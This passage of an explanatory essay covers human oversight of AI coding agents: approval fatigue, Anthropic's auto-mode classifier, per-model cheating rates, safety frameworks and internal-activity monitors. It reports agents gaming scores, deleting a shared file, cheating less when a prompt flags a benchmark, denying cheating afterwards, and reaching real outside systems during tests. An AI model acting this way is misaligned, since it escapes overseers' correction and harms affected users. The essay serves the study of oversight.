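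Many users had automated their approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without their approval, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that shows how well people catch dangerous requests. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals imply these results:

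| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Adding the testers' judgement to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

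These figures may be too pessimistic about ordinary users, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But fatigue alone cannot explain a catch rate of 17% among people who had only just started.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomized, so users who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data.

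### Do users watch the riskier models more closely?

The amount of supervision an agent needs depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

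The table combines results from the tracker with others that InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
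| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor predictor of a model's result, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A company that switches to a cheaper model from the same developer could therefore change what its users have to do without telling them.

The formula for the best decision threshold shows how large that change could be. Suppose again that missing a bad run is ten times as harmful as a false alarm. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the user should intervene only on evidence at least 12 times as common in bad runs as in good ones. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the threshold is about 0.06, so the user should check every run unless the evidence is more than about 17 times as common in good runs as in bad ones.

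It is unknown whether users make any such adjustment. Anthropic's 97% figure covers all of Claude Code, and no developer seems to have published approval rates for each model. Researchers could find out by giving people the same tasks with two models and telling only half the people how often each model cheats. If the informed half did not check the model that cheats more any more closely, publishing cheating rates would help people choose a model but not supervise it.

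Users also can't assume that the rate measured in a test will hold in their own work, because the tasks differ and the model may behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs in one artificial environment, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt identified it as a benchmark. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and came from a few days' work. If they hold more widely, a low rate in a test could partly reflect a model's ability to recognise tests.

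Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks had tried it, and most would not admit it afterwards. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models, each over 475 runs. AISI found the cheating with an automated monitor and treats its figures as lower bounds, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

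Users may also notice some failures more easily than others. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of agents misbehaving. An automated classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking, a form of cheating. Overeagerness may be more common, but a deleted file is also easier to notice than a test result that an agent obtained by cheating.

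### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of current agents makes oversight worse. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each action, foreseeing its consequences and following a plan that changes faster than they can read it. Repeated requests for approval become routine. Users also practise the underlying task less, so they become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983, because operators are least prepared for the rare failures in which the automation most needs correcting.

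Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce agents that write more confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which are even harder to review properly.

Some parts of this argument have more support than others. Anthropic's experiment is consistent with the claim that people pay less attention as they give more approvals. The evidence that people lose skills comes largely from other uses of AI and from users' own reports. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

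They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while a plan is under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These differences may make adaptation harder, but they don't rule it out.

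Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They partly agree, but reading an explanation takes attention that users are short of, and can increase misplaced trust. A third objection is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% makes this objection stronger for that model than it looked in August, but a user of Gemini 3.8 Flash cannot rely on it.

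The paper's remedies for developers include making users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, grouping related actions so that users can review them together, and stopping the agent before consequential steps until somebody has explicitly verified them. It advises employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The paper does not test these remedies, and there is reason for caution about the first, because judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help in the heart-sound study.

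Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output, much as Anthropic's researchers did, and respond to a miss with a break, a rotation or retraining. This would give them a real trigger for intervening with an individual overseer. But if staff caught errors as rarely as the paid testers did, about 86% of them would miss the first planted error. A break would be a poor remedy for people who miss most errors even when rested, and the employer would do better to change the review itself.

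Auto mode follows some of this advice and conflicts with the rest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend supplementing human review with automated checks and clear limits on what an agent may do without approval, whereas auto mode replaces most of that review. This spares users hundreds of routine decisions but gives them less reason to follow the work, so they may be less able to judge the few actions they are still asked to approve.

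One compromise in the 2026 literature is to match previews and approvals to an action's impact. An agent could read a file without asking and present small, reversible edits together at the end. Before deleting 400 customer records, it would have to display the list, state whether a backup exists and wait for approval. The type of action is a poor measure of impact because, as Chen and colleagues observe, a single click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. The agent's own assessment is also unreliable. Anthropic designed its classifier partly to catch agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy, and such an agent would rate its action as harmless. The product therefore needs an independent way to determine what the action will affect.

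### Triggers for the company

Developers' safety frameworks also connect findings to action, but the person who must act is usually a manager deciding whether to release a model. In a typical framework, the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, compares the results with thresholds it set earlier, and chooses safeguards accordingly. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore released the model with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

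Some frameworks sort models into risk zones. Developers may release a green-zone model with routine monitoring. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. Developers must suspend development or release of a red-zone model until they have reduced the risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds mitigations to this kind of assessment, including a method for repairing software vulnerabilities more successfully.

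Users can't rely on any of these thresholds to decide when to stop an agent, because a model can be far below every catastrophic-risk threshold and still delete a company's database.

Incidents can also prompt company decisions. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems on four occasions. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had left the models online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three cases in July and found the fourth, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

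The assumption that the tests were offline was easy to monitor. A rule that stopped a test as soon as the agent reached a public internet address could have ended these runs within moments, without anyone having to judge the model's intentions.

After the first disclosures, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) resembles a safety case because it builds this assessment from explicit claims, such as that expected harm from known misalignment is low. Under a 2024 proposal for dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, software would also alert the responsible people when a safety performance indicator crosses its threshold. Anthropic attributed its revision to greater uncertainty, which is a judgement rather than a preset trigger.

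The same report updated the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but a company that can change its own threshold can also do so to avoid crossing it. Outsiders should therefore compare new results with both the old and new thresholds, as Denney and Pai do for the taxiing aircraft.

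Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* contains another kind of commitment, a goal with a deadline. The company committed to building, by January 2027, an internal system that could match outside experts at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and it completed the system in October 2026. The deadline puts pressure on the company to do the work, but no event during an agent's use triggers that work.

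Claude Code has a trigger that applies to the whole session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control back to the user. If it has no way to ask the user, it ends the session. The condition, the action and the person responsible are all clear. The weakness is that the user, who may not have looked at the work for hours, has to decide what to do about an agent that has just attempted several risky actions.

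### What the rules for frontier models require

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while its separate rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. Developers must give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. This duty covers the first step in the longer chain, from the developer to the product company, but not the second, from the product company to the user.

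Developers of the most capable models have additional duties, and can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to define levels of risk, decide in advance what safeguards each level needs, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release. It must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These reporting duties have triggers and deadlines, but the action they require is to inform a regulator.

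California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, works similarly. Large frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and a safety framework that includes how they use thresholds to assess catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Users can read the published documents, but neither SB 53 nor the code requires a product to display the relevant finding when an agent asks for approval.

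### Monitors inside the model

Users who want to supervise an agent more closely can read the reasoning it writes out as it works, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

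Anthropic is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The company already uses tools that translate this activity into text to help monitor models in use, but according to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors also serve the developer's staff first. If one detected that an agent was about to exceed its instructions, it would help the user only if the product blocked the action or displayed a warning in time.
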